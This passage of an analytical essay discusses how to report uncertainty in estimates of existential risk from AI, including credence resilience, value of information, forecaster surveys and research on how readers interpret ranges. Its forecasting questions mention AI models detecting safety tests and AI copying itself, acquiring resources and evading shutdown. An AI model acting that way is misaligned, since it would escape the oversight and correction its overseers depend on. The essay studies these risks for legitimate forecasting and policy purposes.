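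Shapley effects give each of the two premises about 44% of the variance in the result. Iooss and Prieur recommend these effects for correlated inputs because they are never negative and always add up to 100%. But the equal split comes from the sharing rule, and doesn't show that the two premises are equally responsible in the world. If rapid AI progress makes both premises likely, the most useful thing to investigate is the pace of that progress, which isn't one of the components.

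One solution is to add the shared cause to the model. Murray and colleagues suggest this in their methodology paper for causes such as an attacker's skill, which affects many steps of an attack. Their models still leave out some links, including the likelihood that more attackers will try if success becomes easier. When an assessor can't identify the cause, it is safer to report one share of the variance for the correlated components as a group. In the example, premises 3 and 5 together explain 86% of the variance.

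## Stating how far each number would move with more evidence

An assessor who gives premise 3 a range from 10% to 70% shows that the number is uncertain, but not how much evidence or thought it would take to change it. The credence might reach 10% after an afternoon's reading, after ten years of experiments, or never. The less a credence would move after a given amount of further evidence or thought, the more resilient it is. An assessor can report resilience beside the number, for example "40%, and I expect a year of safety research to move it by about 10 points".

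### Two ways to be at 50%

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that a coin will land heads, and a 50% chance that it is now before noon in a town they have never heard of. The credence about the coin is resilient, because a long study of ordinary coins would leave it close to 50%. The credence about the town would move to nearly 0% or 100% after a few seconds online. Gregory Lewis uses these examples in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* to separate uncertainty about chance events from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. He admits that the two can be hard to tell apart, since someone who knew more might be able to predict whether a country will suffer a famine this year, even though it may look like a matter of chance.

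The philosopher Brian Skyrms discussed the property much earlier, in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity* (1977). A commenter who summarised that paper under Lewis's essay suggested measuring resilience by people's bets on how future evidence would change a probability, just as bets on an event measure the probability itself. The commenter also noticed a difficulty. The answer depends on which evidence we have in mind, such as what the person will actually learn, what they could work out by thinking hard, or what a superforecaster would say in their place. (Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of predicting events.)

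Great weight of evidence usually makes a credence resilient, but resilience has the practical advantage that an assessor can state it in percentage points.

### Lewis's case for precise numbers

Lewis thinks people should give a precise estimate and state its uncertainty beside it. People often round their estimates instead, or replace them with a phrase like "fairly unlikely", to avoid seeming overconfident. He thinks this is a mistake because the reader gets a slightly worse estimate and still doesn't know how uncertain it is. For example, "roughly 10%" might or might not rule out 30%.

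Rounding errors also carry through later calculations. Rounding a 12% risk of famine to 10% makes every figure that depends on it a sixth too low. In Carlsmith's chain, 65% and 95% lie halfway between multiples of 10%, so rounding them up gives a total of 6.3% and rounding them down gives 4.1%.

Lewis offers two ways to state the uncertainty. When the true value will become known, an assessor can give a range that is 95% likely to contain it, such as 130 to 190 cm for a guess that Alice is 165 cm tall. When it won't, the assessor can compare the guess with a better-informed estimator's. Lewis's example is a 12% chance of famine in South Sudan, which he would expect to move by 6 points if he spent another five hours on it. The better estimator can also be hypothetical, as when he gives a range of 0% to 45% for what the median superforecaster would say. This second method suits AI risk because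 people may one day learn whether premise 3 was true, but they will never learn what probability Carlsmith should have given it in 2021.

One objection in the comments was that a man in a pub who hears "12.4%" will take the speaker for an expert, because he won't see how else anyone could be so exact. Another was that listeners may fix on the first number and ignore whatever follows it, though the commenter who raised this had no evidence of how large the effect is. Lewis replied that if listeners are going to fix on a number, it may as well be the most accurate one available. He was willing to say "roughly 12%", and to round when the audience would otherwise misunderstand or when little depends on the answer.

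A third objection, which matters more for decomposed estimates, came from a reader who preferred ranges because they are short, familiar and harder to lose. A careless modeller can enter the precise number and drop the remark about resilience. Something similar happened when people quoted Carlsmith's six numbers without his comments. A separate column for resilience in the table of components would make this loss less likely but wouldn't prevent it.

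The last objection, which is also the argument for imprecise probabilities, was that precise credences are unjustifiable because nobody can explain why a number shouldn't be 1% higher. Stating resilience doesn't resolve this, since someone who can't defend 40% over 41% can't defend an expected movement of exactly 10 points either. But a range can itself express resilience, as Bob's did in the election example. Another commenter usually uses "30–50%" to mean an 80% chance that longer thought would lead to a number between those limits, though the reader still needs to know how much more thought the commenter has in mind.

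### Movement without an expected direction

An assessor can expect a credence to move a long way, but can't expect it to move up or down on average. If E is a possible finding, then

P(X) = P(E) × P(X | E) + P(not E) × P(X | not E)

The present credence must equal the average of the possible future credences, weighted by how likely each one is. For example, if Carlsmith learned that premise 1 was true, his total would rise from 5.1% to 7.9%, and if he learned that it was false, the total would fall to zero. He gives premise 1 a 65% chance, and 65% of 7.9% is 5.1%. The total is therefore more likely to rise than to fall, but the fall would be larger, so the expected change is zero.

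How far a credence moves depends on how much evidence it already summarises. Suppose a 40% credence is worth n observations, meaning that the assessor treats it like a record of n past cases of which 40% were favourable. After one more case, the credence becomes

If an estimate of 0.40 is given the weight of n observed cases, one more case moves it to (0.40 × n + 1) ÷ (n + 1) if the case is favourable, and to (0.40 × n) ÷ (n + 1) if it is not.

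| What the 40% is worth | After one favourable case | After one unfavourable case | Average size of the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 observations | 52% | 32% | 9.6 points |
| 400 observations | 40.1% | 39.9% | 0.1 points |

In both rows there is a 40% chance of the favourable case, so the average future credence is still 40%.

This lets us check ranges chosen by judgement. If we treat the illustrative ranges as uniform distributions over where each credence might settle, the range for premise 3 has the same variance as a 40% credence based on 7 observations, and the range for premise 6 has the same variance as a 95% credence based on 56. The ranges therefore imply that premise 6 has eight times as much evidence as premise 3, which is the same backwards ranking that Kyburg's measure of weight gave.

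The averaging rule also limits large movements. A person who now gives an event a probability of 5% can't think there is more than a 50% chance of ever reaching 10%, because a 50% chance of 10% already accounts for the whole 5%. The rule even applies to remarks like Lewis's that an hour's thought would move his 37% up or down by a factor of two. The results would be 74% and 18.5%, which average 37% only if the fall is twice as likely as the rise.

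More evidence can move credences near 0% or 100% only a little on average. Learning for certain whether a claim is true changes a credence of p by 2p(1 − p) on average, which is 48 points for a credence of 40% but only 9.5 points for one of 95%. An assessor who expects the 95% credence in premise 6 to move by 5 points therefore expects more than half of the largest possible average movement.

### An hour's thought, a year or a named experiment

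A claim that a credence is resilient means little without a horizon, the amount of further evidence or thought that the assessor has in mind. For the same state of knowledge, the 40% credence worth four observations, the standard deviation of the change is about 10 points after one more case and 19 points after ten, and it approaches 22 points as the number of cases grows without limit.

Which premise's probability would move most can also depend on the time horizon. An hour of hard thought might shift premise 6 considerably, because the question is largely moral and Carlsmith had spent so little time on it, but a year of experiments on AI systems might barely affect it. Premise 1 already rested on a body of forecasting work in 2021, so another hour of thought would have added little, but a year of unexpectedly fast or slow AI progress could have moved it a long way.

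A named experiment is the most informative horizon because the assessor must commit to a response before seeing the result. Suppose researchers plan to test whether safety training still works when a model can't tell that it is in a test. An assessor of premise 3 thinks there is a 70% chance that the training will work, and would lower the credence from 40% to 34% if it does. By the averaging rule, the credence must rise to (40% − 0.70 × 34%) ÷ 0.30, or 54%, if the training fails. An assessor who finds 54% far too high or too low has to change one of the other three numbers.

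A statement of how far an estimate would move with more evidence should also leave out changes of mood. Carlsmith reports that his central estimate drifted between about 1% and 10% without any new evidence. Averaging the estimates he made on different days would reduce that drift but would not show how he would respond to an experiment.

### Two estimates that moved

Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10% in about a year. This was consistent, because a 5% estimate allows up to an even chance of later reaching 10%. Setting premise 1 (advanced AI is coming) to certainty and leaving the other premises unchanged gives 7.9%. Setting premise 2 (people will want to build it) to certainty as well gives 9.9%. The rest of the increase has to come from premises 3 to 6 or from catastrophes that don't fit the chain.

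The estimates for the later premises already assume the first two are true, so learning that they are true shouldn't by itself change those estimates. Learning when the systems will arrive might. If they arrive earlier than expected, there will have been less time to work on making them safe, which is a reason to raise the estimate for premise 3.

A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum made a larger revision, from 3.38% to 17.42%, in a little over a year. Both estimates started from a product of probabilities for eleven claims about AI, which rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. In the earlier version, the writer cut this product more than tenfold, partly because past predictions of the end of the world had failed and partly because AI developers and government officials did not seem alarmed. A year later, the writer rejected both reasons and kept only an adjustment towards the much lower estimates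 of superforecasters. The old cut would have reduced the new product to about 4%.

Notes on the resilience of the eleven components would have shown almost none of this, because the fragile part of the estimate was the adjustment at the end. An assessor who adjusts a product by judgement, as Carlsmith did when he added a percentage point or two for omitted routes, should also report how far that adjustment might move.

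### Movements that would change a decision

Whether a credence needs more work depends on what someone will do with the total. Suppose a government will act if the risk is above 3%. If one premise varies within its illustrative range while the others stay at Carlsmith's figures, only premise 3 or 5 can bring the total below 3%, and either would have to fall below about 23% to do so. If the government's threshold is 1% instead, no single premise can reverse the decision, because even the lowest value for premise 3 or 5 leaves the total at 1.3%.

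Testing one premise at a time can make a decision look more robust to new evidence than it is. Lowering premise 3 to 25% gives a total of 3.2%, and lowering premise 4 to 50% gives 4.0%, so neither change alone would stop a government that acts at 3%. Making both changes gives 2.5%, which would. Both could easily happen together, since both premises rest on the instrumental convergence thesis. An assessor should therefore ask how a finding would change every premise it bears on.

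The value of information from such findings is the expected cost of acting now minus the expected cost of acting after learning them. Suppose again that a catastrophe would cost 100 units, but that the full safeguard costs only 3, so the threshold for adopting it is 3%. At a total risk of 5.1%, the government adopts the safeguard and pays 3. Suppose a study would move premise 3 to either 10% or 70%, with equal chances. At 70%, the total risk is 9.0% and the government still pays 3. At 10%, the total risk is 1.3%, so the government drops the safeguard and accepts an expected loss of 1.3. The average cost falls from 3 to 2.14, so the study is worth up to 0.86 units.

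| Cost of the safeguard | Value of a study that moves premise 3 to 30% or 50% | Value of a study that moves it to 10% or 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 1.86 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A study that could change a credence by 10 points is worth nothing if the government would do the same thing whatever the result. Both studies are worth most when the safeguard costs 5 units, which puts the present estimate almost exactly at the threshold. At 10 units, the government doesn't adopt the safeguard now, and neither study could change that.

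Lewis thinks that if a conclusion changes when 12% becomes 10%, that is a reason to investigate the 12%, rather than to dismiss the conclusion as too fragile, as some people do. If there is no time to investigate, or if careful study leaves the uncertainty unchanged, the unrounded number is still the best available basis for the decision.

### The value of information for an interval

These calculations need a single probability for each result of the study. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, extends them to sets of probabilities and finds that the value of information can then be defined in two ways. The first is how much the information is worth to someone who follows a particular rule for acting on an interval. The second is the range from the lowest to the highest ordinary value of information across the probabilities in the set.

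The two approaches can disagree sharply. Suppose a funder must choose between a research programme that succeeds only if alignment is hard and one that succeeds only if it is easy. Success is worth 1 unit, and the probability that alignment is hard is somewhere between 20% and 80%. At a probability of 50%, either programme has an expected value of 0.5. Learning the truth first would guarantee success and raise that value to 1, so the information is worth 0.5. At 20% or 80%, the better programme has an expected value of 0.8, so the information is worth only 0.2. The ordinary value of the information therefore ranges from 0.2 to 0.5, depending on the probability used.

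Under the worst-case rule, a funder values each programme at only 0.2, so learning the truth raises the guaranteed value from 0.2 to 1, a gain of 0.8. This gain is larger than the value of the information at any single probability in the set. Iskandar proves that this can happen, and warns that the information's value under a rule can't be inferred from the ends of the range. The gain also depends on the available options. If the funder could toss a coin to choose a programme, the guaranteed value before learning anything would be 0.5, and the gain would fall to 0.5.

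Reporting both figures shows how much a research decision depends on the rule. In this example, a study that costs 0.1 is worth buying at every probability in the set, while one that costs 0.3 is worth it only at some of them. A study that costs 0.6 is worth buying only for someone who follows the worst-case rule. Rules that permit several options, such as E-admissibility, give no single value until the funder adds a way to choose among them.

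### What 22 forecasters expected to learn by 2030

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used similar ideas to study why people disagree about AI risk. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than Carlsmith did, as extinction or a collapse of the population or the world economy lasting at least a million years, so an AI takeover that left most people alive and the economy intact would not count.

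| | Sceptics | Concerned participants |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters and 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |

Eight weeks of reading, video calls and written debate moved both medians very little, so they were fairly resilient to discussion over that period. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full account of the project, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main reason, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

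The participants and researchers suggested about 250 questions that could shift people's estimates, most of them about events before 2030. The participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of these and spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. For each question, they gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. The researchers used the averaging rule to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

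They scored each question by how much its answer would be expected to change a person's estimate. If U is the catastrophe and C is the event in the question, the score is

P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

where D measures the distance between a new estimate q and an old estimate p:

D(q, p) = q × log(q ÷ p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) ÷ (1 − p))

A question can be scored by how much a forecaster expects its answer to improve her own score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability she gave to what actually happens. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with someone who gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show an ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate of catastrophe rises to 28%, and if it doesn't, it falls to 15.7%. The question scores 0.0045, about 2% of the score for a question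 whose answer would reveal with certainty whether the catastrophe would happen. This was a relatively good question by the project's standards.

The researchers call this score the value of information, but it measures a change in belief, not an improvement in a decision. A government that would adopt a safeguard whether the estimate was 15.7% or 28% would gain nothing from the answer.

A second score measured how much closer two people's forecasts would be after they learned the answer to a question. The highest-scoring question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The forecasts of the middle-ranked pair of participants were as follows:

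| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap after 2030 at 21.48 points, a reduction of about 5% calculated on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the two possible gaps, weighted by the pair's combined forecast of 22%, gives 21.7 points. On either calculation, learning the answer would narrow the expected gap by about one point. It shrinks mainly because the concerned participant would worry less if testers found nothing, although the gap would widen if they found dangerous abilities.

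Part of the reason is that the sceptics' estimates were so low. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of it ever passing 1%, so a sceptic's expected movement must be tiny in percentage points. Expressing scores as a share of the maximum adjusts for this. Each participant's best question captured a median of 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics, so no question came close to settling the matter for a typical member of either group.

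The two groups would also update on different evidence. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the concerned group it was whether well-known alignment researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic would not update at all on the alignment researchers' change of view. A credence can therefore be resilient to one kind of evidence and sensitive to another, which a single figure for its resilience would not show.

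More informative questions may exist. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, mostly AI and existential risk experts, and drew 75 questions from the interviews. Eight superforecasters then forecast how the answers to these questions would change their estimates of human extinction from AI. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites. The most informative question overall, about AI causing large numbers of deaths followed by an ineffectual response, still achieved only 6.3% of the maximum possible score.

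### Whether people move as they expect to

All of these scores assume that people can predict their own revisions, and there is little evidence about how well they can. The adversarial collaboration gives some reason to doubt it. Concerned participants often expected that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the project, one from 60% to 30%, because governments and the public had begun to take the risk more seriously. This doesn't show that such forecasts are usually wrong, since only three people are involved and they were responding to a general change in attitudes rather than to a specific policy.

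The forecasts of revisions were not very resilient themselves. One question asked about two AI disasters, the second much worse than the first. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant expected to raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 37% if both occurred. After about an hour on a more detailed version of the question, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Some participants may have reasoned that early disasters would prompt a strong response, while others took them as a sign that worse was coming.

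Researchers can test such forecasts directly once the questions resolve. McCaslin and colleagues propose following up from 2030 to see whether forecasters update their views as they expected to.

Individual assessors can record how far they expect their estimates to move and how far they actually move. Lewis suggests that someone who expects five more hours of work to move an estimate by 6 points should sometimes do the work and see how far it moves. Such records would help answer a commenter's question about whether people who are good at forecasting events are also good at forecasting their own revisions.

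Even an accurate forecast that an estimate won't move can mislead a reader, because it can reflect either strong evidence or a closed mind. Someone who has examined hundreds of relevant cases and someone who ignores all evidence may both report that nothing next year will change their 40%. One sceptic in the collaboration began with an estimate of 0.0000001%. To be consistent, this person would have to believe that the chance of ever learning enough to raise it to 1% is less than one in a million. That might be justified for a lottery with known odds, but it is hard to justify for a technology that nobody has built.

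A reader can tell the two cases apart by asking what evidence the credence already accounts for and which specific finding would change it. For premise 3, an assessor who says that no safety test result would change the 40% should be able to explain why such tests are uninformative. If the explanation is that models detect the tests, then a test they could not detect should change the number.

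## What readers understand from ranges, grades and confidence statements

An assessor may grade premise 3, give it a range and say how far next year's evidence could change the estimate, and readers may still remember only "40%". Psychologists and political scientists have tested how people understand ranges, verbal terms and statements of confidence, using official statistics, climate findings, health advice and military decisions. None of the experiments below gave readers a product of conditional probabilities, so applying the results to an estimate like Carlsmith's is an inference.

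### Words in place of probabilities

The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, but most of the public reads the phrase differently. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. People read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. One group could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, while the other saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". In every sample, people interpreted the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended.

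Showing numbers beside the words raised the share of people who interpreted the terms as the IPCC does from 27% to only 40%, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news summary of the study. Budescu blames part of the problem on the definitions, because the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrower and more extreme than in ordinary usage. Definitions based on how Americans use the words matched about 40% of answers from Australian and British readers, compared with 26% for the IPCC's definitions.

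Misreadings like these could compound in a chain. If an assessor calls six components "very likely" and means 90% for each, their product is 53%. A reader who takes each one to mean 75% would get 18%. In Carlsmith's chain the errors would partly cancel, because readers would take his four high figures to be lower than he meant and his two 40% figures to be higher.

The survey supports printing a number beside every verbal probability, but it didn't test which should come first. *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, a guide from the Analysts' Uncertainty Toolkit for people who advise decision-makers, recommends giving the number and using the words to support it. This is sensible advice, but it isn't an experimental result.

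### Ranges, vague warnings and trust

Many experts worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce their readers' trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people that tested this. In the first, everyone read a short text containing a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the United Kingdom. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and others read that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower".

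The table shows the pooled effects, in standard deviations, compared with giving the figure alone. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Added to the figure | How uncertain it seemed | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A vague statement of uncertainty | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

The range slightly reduced readers' trust in the number and barely reduced their trust in the people who produced it. In the later experiments, a range printed beside the central figure did not significantly reduce trust, but a range printed without one did. Those experiments also found that adding only the word "estimated" didn't make the number seem any less certain.

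The fourth experiment used statistics on immigration, which is as politically divisive as AI risk may become. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but they reacted to the uncertainty the same way as everyone else. Van der Bles and colleagues also ran a test on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers rated an unemployment figure. Adding a range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain (by 0.19 standard deviations) but did not detectably reduce trust.

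Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, repeated the comparison with Covid-19 figures and 10,519 people in 12 countries. On a seven-point scale, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points and a vague statement lowered it by 0.26. A second study, of 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, included a forecast, which is closer to an AI risk estimate. Some participants read that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week, and others also saw a range from 371 to 1,081. The range had no significant effect on trust.

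These findings favour a range with a central figure over a vague warning if the author wants to be believed. But an assessor of AI risk should want readers to trust a poorly supported number less, and ranges may not achieve this. In the British study, readers found the forecast with a range no more uncertain than the forecast without one. In van der Bles and colleagues' second experiment, halving or doubling the range did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed to readers, perhaps because they had no way to judge whether the range was wide. Ranges may preserve trust partly because some readers hardly notice them.

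An assessor should therefore explain the range in words. For example, "10% to 70%" could be followed by "I would not be surprised to end up anywhere in this range after a year's research, so treat the 40% as a rough guess". The Toolkit adds that readers may assume all values in a range are equally likely if the range is given alone, and that values near the middle are more likely if it is given around a best estimate. Assessors should say whether they mean either of these.

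The product interval for Carlsmith's estimate is also far wider than any range tested in these experiments. Its upper bound is 212 times its lower bound. In the widest range that van der Bles and colleagues used, a fall in unemployment of between 17,000 and 215,000, the upper bound is about 13 times the lower. Readers who are untroubled by that range might still dismiss Carlsmith's altogether.

### Labels for the quality of evidence

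Health researchers have tested labels that resemble evidence grades. *The effects of quality of evidence communication* reports two trials on Covid-19 advice. In the first, 949 people saw evidence described as high or low quality, or as high or low certainty. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty*, which reports later trials in Norway and the United States, notes that low labels in the earlier research made advice about eye protection seem less trustworthy. In the later trials, people who saw a statement of overall uncertainty were less likely to say they would wear glasses for protection, whether the statement used plain language or the standard terms of GRADE, the system for grading medical evidence.

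Readers respond to grades, but their response could mislead them about AI risk. Someone deciding whether to wear glasses can reasonably do less when the evidence for a benefit is weak. A "weak" grade on premise 3, however, means the right number could be well above or well below 40%. A reader who worries less because of the grade has mistaken it for a lower probability. None of these trials tested whether a sentence explaining the difference would prevent this mistake.

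### Confidence beside a probability

Readers must treat a confidence statement as separate from the probability to use it properly. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser tested this on 223 national security professionals, most of them military officers, at the US National War College. Each participant read about a proposed hostage rescue, a proposed drone strike and a proposed restriction on air travel. In the rescue scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a compound at either 60% or 75%. Three other statements varied at random: whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether more investigation could change their assessment.

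The probability and all three kinds of confidence affected the officers' answers independently. Whether the assessment could change affected willingness to wait about twice as much as it affected any other answer. The table shows average support for gathering more information before acting, on a seven-point scale.

| | Assessment could change | Assessment unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree substantially | 5.32 | 5.01 |
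| Analysts disagree little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

The officers wanted to wait when more investigation could help, whether or not the analysts agreed, but were more willing to act when it couldn't help and the analysts agreed. These responses were sensible, and the officers could not have made these distinctions from a single label of "high" or "low" confidence.

A second experiment suggests that people can also make these distinctions about their own forecasts. Friedman and Zeckhauser asked 1,000 online respondents to estimate probabilities for political questions and rate each of the three kinds of confidence. Respondents gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and their ratings differed systematically from question to question. For instance, they thought they had unusually good evidence about whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, but that reasonable people were unusually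 likely to disagree about it.

These results favour reporting evidence, disagreement and resilience separately, alongside a numerical probability. They don't show that readers could understand this for six premises at once, which would mean 24 pieces of information instead of four. The experiment also didn't compare separate statements with a single confidence level.

Two intelligence judgements show why it matters to separate probability from confidence. In 2007, the CIA director, Michael Hayden, told President Bush that a reactor in Syria was certainly part of a weapons programme, but that he could only say so with low confidence because analysts couldn't find the programme's other parts. Bush decided not to strike the reactor. In 2002, by contrast, a US intelligence estimate judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out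 that this could have meant a 90% probability, or a 60% probability that most analysts accepted.

### The cost of rounding

In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested a claim often made by critics of precise probabilities, that nobody can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance in world politics. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 geopolitical questions, rounded them into broader categories, and measured the loss of accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. Lower scores are better. A 60% forecast, for example, scores 0.16 if the event occurs and 0.36 if it doesn't. If rounding removes only noise, the scores should not get worse.

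| Rounded into | Median increase in error, all forecasters | Median increase, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven categories, as US intelligence guidelines define them | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three categories, like confidence levels | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two categories, like "we judge that" | 22.1% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their errors were small to begin with. For everyone else, rounding to seven categories reduced accuracy very little. Rounding even improved the median score slightly for forecasts below about 14% or above about 86%, where many people had been overconfident.

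Rounding matters more when someone multiplies the results. If Carlsmith had replaced his numbers with seven verbal categories of equal width, premises 1 and 4 would each fall in the category covering 57% to 71%, and a reader could calculate a total anywhere from 1.6% to 8.0%. With three categories, four of his six premises would share the middle label, and the total could range from about 0.5% to 20%. This arithmetic is a better reason than the forecasting results to report numbers for the components, because it holds even if the numbers are rough.

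The forecasting results apply less directly. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, while Carlsmith's estimate covers decades. Friedman and colleagues could also show that the precision was useful because they knew how each question turned out, and nobody can run that check on premise 5. About three-quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, as are all six of Carlsmith's figures, and a component of this kind probably doesn't need to be more precise. This is compatible with Lewis's argument against rounding, which is strongest when a lot depends on the answer.

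### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has three ways to persuade a sceptic, and that none of them works for existential risk from AI. There are no similar past events to count, and there is no reliable theory like the one that lets scientists extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones. That leaves personal judgement, which varies enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least 100 times smaller.

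A good record on other questions wouldn't show which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never reports anything below 1%. Telling them apart reliably would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score. A forecaster could therefore report one-in-a-million risks as 1% risks for an entire career without being detected.

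They also suspect that scoring rules encourage forecasters with a wide range of estimates to report a number near the top of that range. This part of their case is weaker because, as they explain in a footnote, the rules encourage people to report the mean, which is the right number for a single event.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that probability estimates carry false authority because people assume a number comes from a sound method, since most published probabilities do. Experts turn vague fears into precise-looking figures, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called her views techno-optimistic because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify doing so with more than a guess.

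### Whether numbers look too rigorous

One version of the complaint about false authority is that numbers create an illusion of rigour. If so, people who see numbers should be readier to act and less interested in further information. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* by giving people military scenarios that described the same chances either in words, such as "likely", or as percentages, such as 65%.

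Among 199 officials who read about a hostage rescue, average support for the mission fell from 5.33 to 4.52 on a seven-point scale when the probabilities were given as numbers, and support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Support also fell by 0.45 points among 1,458 online respondents, but it barely changed among another 208 officials.

This is good evidence against the idea that numbers make people reckless, but it only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. The experiment compared giving numbers with giving words, not with giving no estimate, and officials who read "likely" may have taken it to mean more than 65%. It is also unclear what caution would mean for AI, because officials might disagree about whether it is reckless to restrict a valuable technology on weak evidence or to let companies continue.

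When respondents estimated probabilities themselves, those who used percentages were more overconfident than those who chose among seven phrases, and the effect was largest among the least accurate people. This is a reason for assessors to be cautious about figures near 0% and 100%, such as the 95% for premise 6.

### What leaving out the number would hide

The usual reply to the objection is that a decision-maker who refuses to use a probability still relies on one. If a safeguard costs a twentieth as much as the catastrophe it would prevent, a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 5%, and leaving the number out of the report only makes that judgement harder to challenge.

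Friedman and colleagues' forecasting paper opens with the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion. Before the invasion, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but their written report to President Kennedy said the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author thought readers would understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable. Although the 30% was a subjective guess, Kennedy would have been better off seeing it.

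Narayanan and Kapoor's essay claims that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A reader made a similar point in the comments, asking how anyone could know this if the risk is too uncertain to estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be beneficial even if the risk is negligible, and the reader replied that the policies should also be beneficial if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, because restrictions limit people's freedom. Better probability estimates wouldn't settle who should bear that burden.

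### How far second-order information answers the objection

Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain clearly the process and evidence behind each forecast, so that policymakers can judge whether it is good enough. They don't ask forecasters to stop publishing. Grades, ranges and statements of resilience provide much of this explanation, and so would Lohn's separate figures for Belief and Plausibility. For example, readers would be unlikely to mistake the estimate for premise 6 for a measurement if it were given as "95%, based on a brief moral argument".

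Grading the premises honestly doesn't make the estimate reliable. If most of them are graded "weak", a policymaker who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor will see this as confirmation that the total shouldn't influence policy. The ranges are also guesses, and presenting them with a simulation and a graph could give the estimate a new kind of false authority. The Toolkit warns against presenting a range as the final analysis when it omits substantial uncertainties, and says that if little has been quantified, it may be better to give no numbers. The interval from 0.14% to 30% omits every route to catastrophe outside the six premises, and readers should be told this wherever the interval appears.

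Annotations also don't show which assumptions about people's behaviour an estimate is based on. Another commenter on the essay noted that asteroid risk has a natural baseline, the chance of an impact if nobody tries to prevent it, whereas making an AI system controllable is part of making it a good product. Carlsmith's 65% for premise 4 already allows for some precautions by firms and governments. Someone who wants to know what a new regulation would achieve needs to know which precautions the 65% includes.

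Narayanan and Kapoor cite Friedman and Zeckhauser's three kinds of confidence and say that AI risk forecasts do badly on two of them, evidence and the range of reasonable opinion. They don't discuss the third, whether new information would change the forecasts, but they argue elsewhere that little evidence that could change them is available. If they are right, waiting for better estimates has little value. A government would have to choose a policy using the poor estimates it has, and a decision not to restrict AI would depend on those estimates as much as a decision to restrict it.

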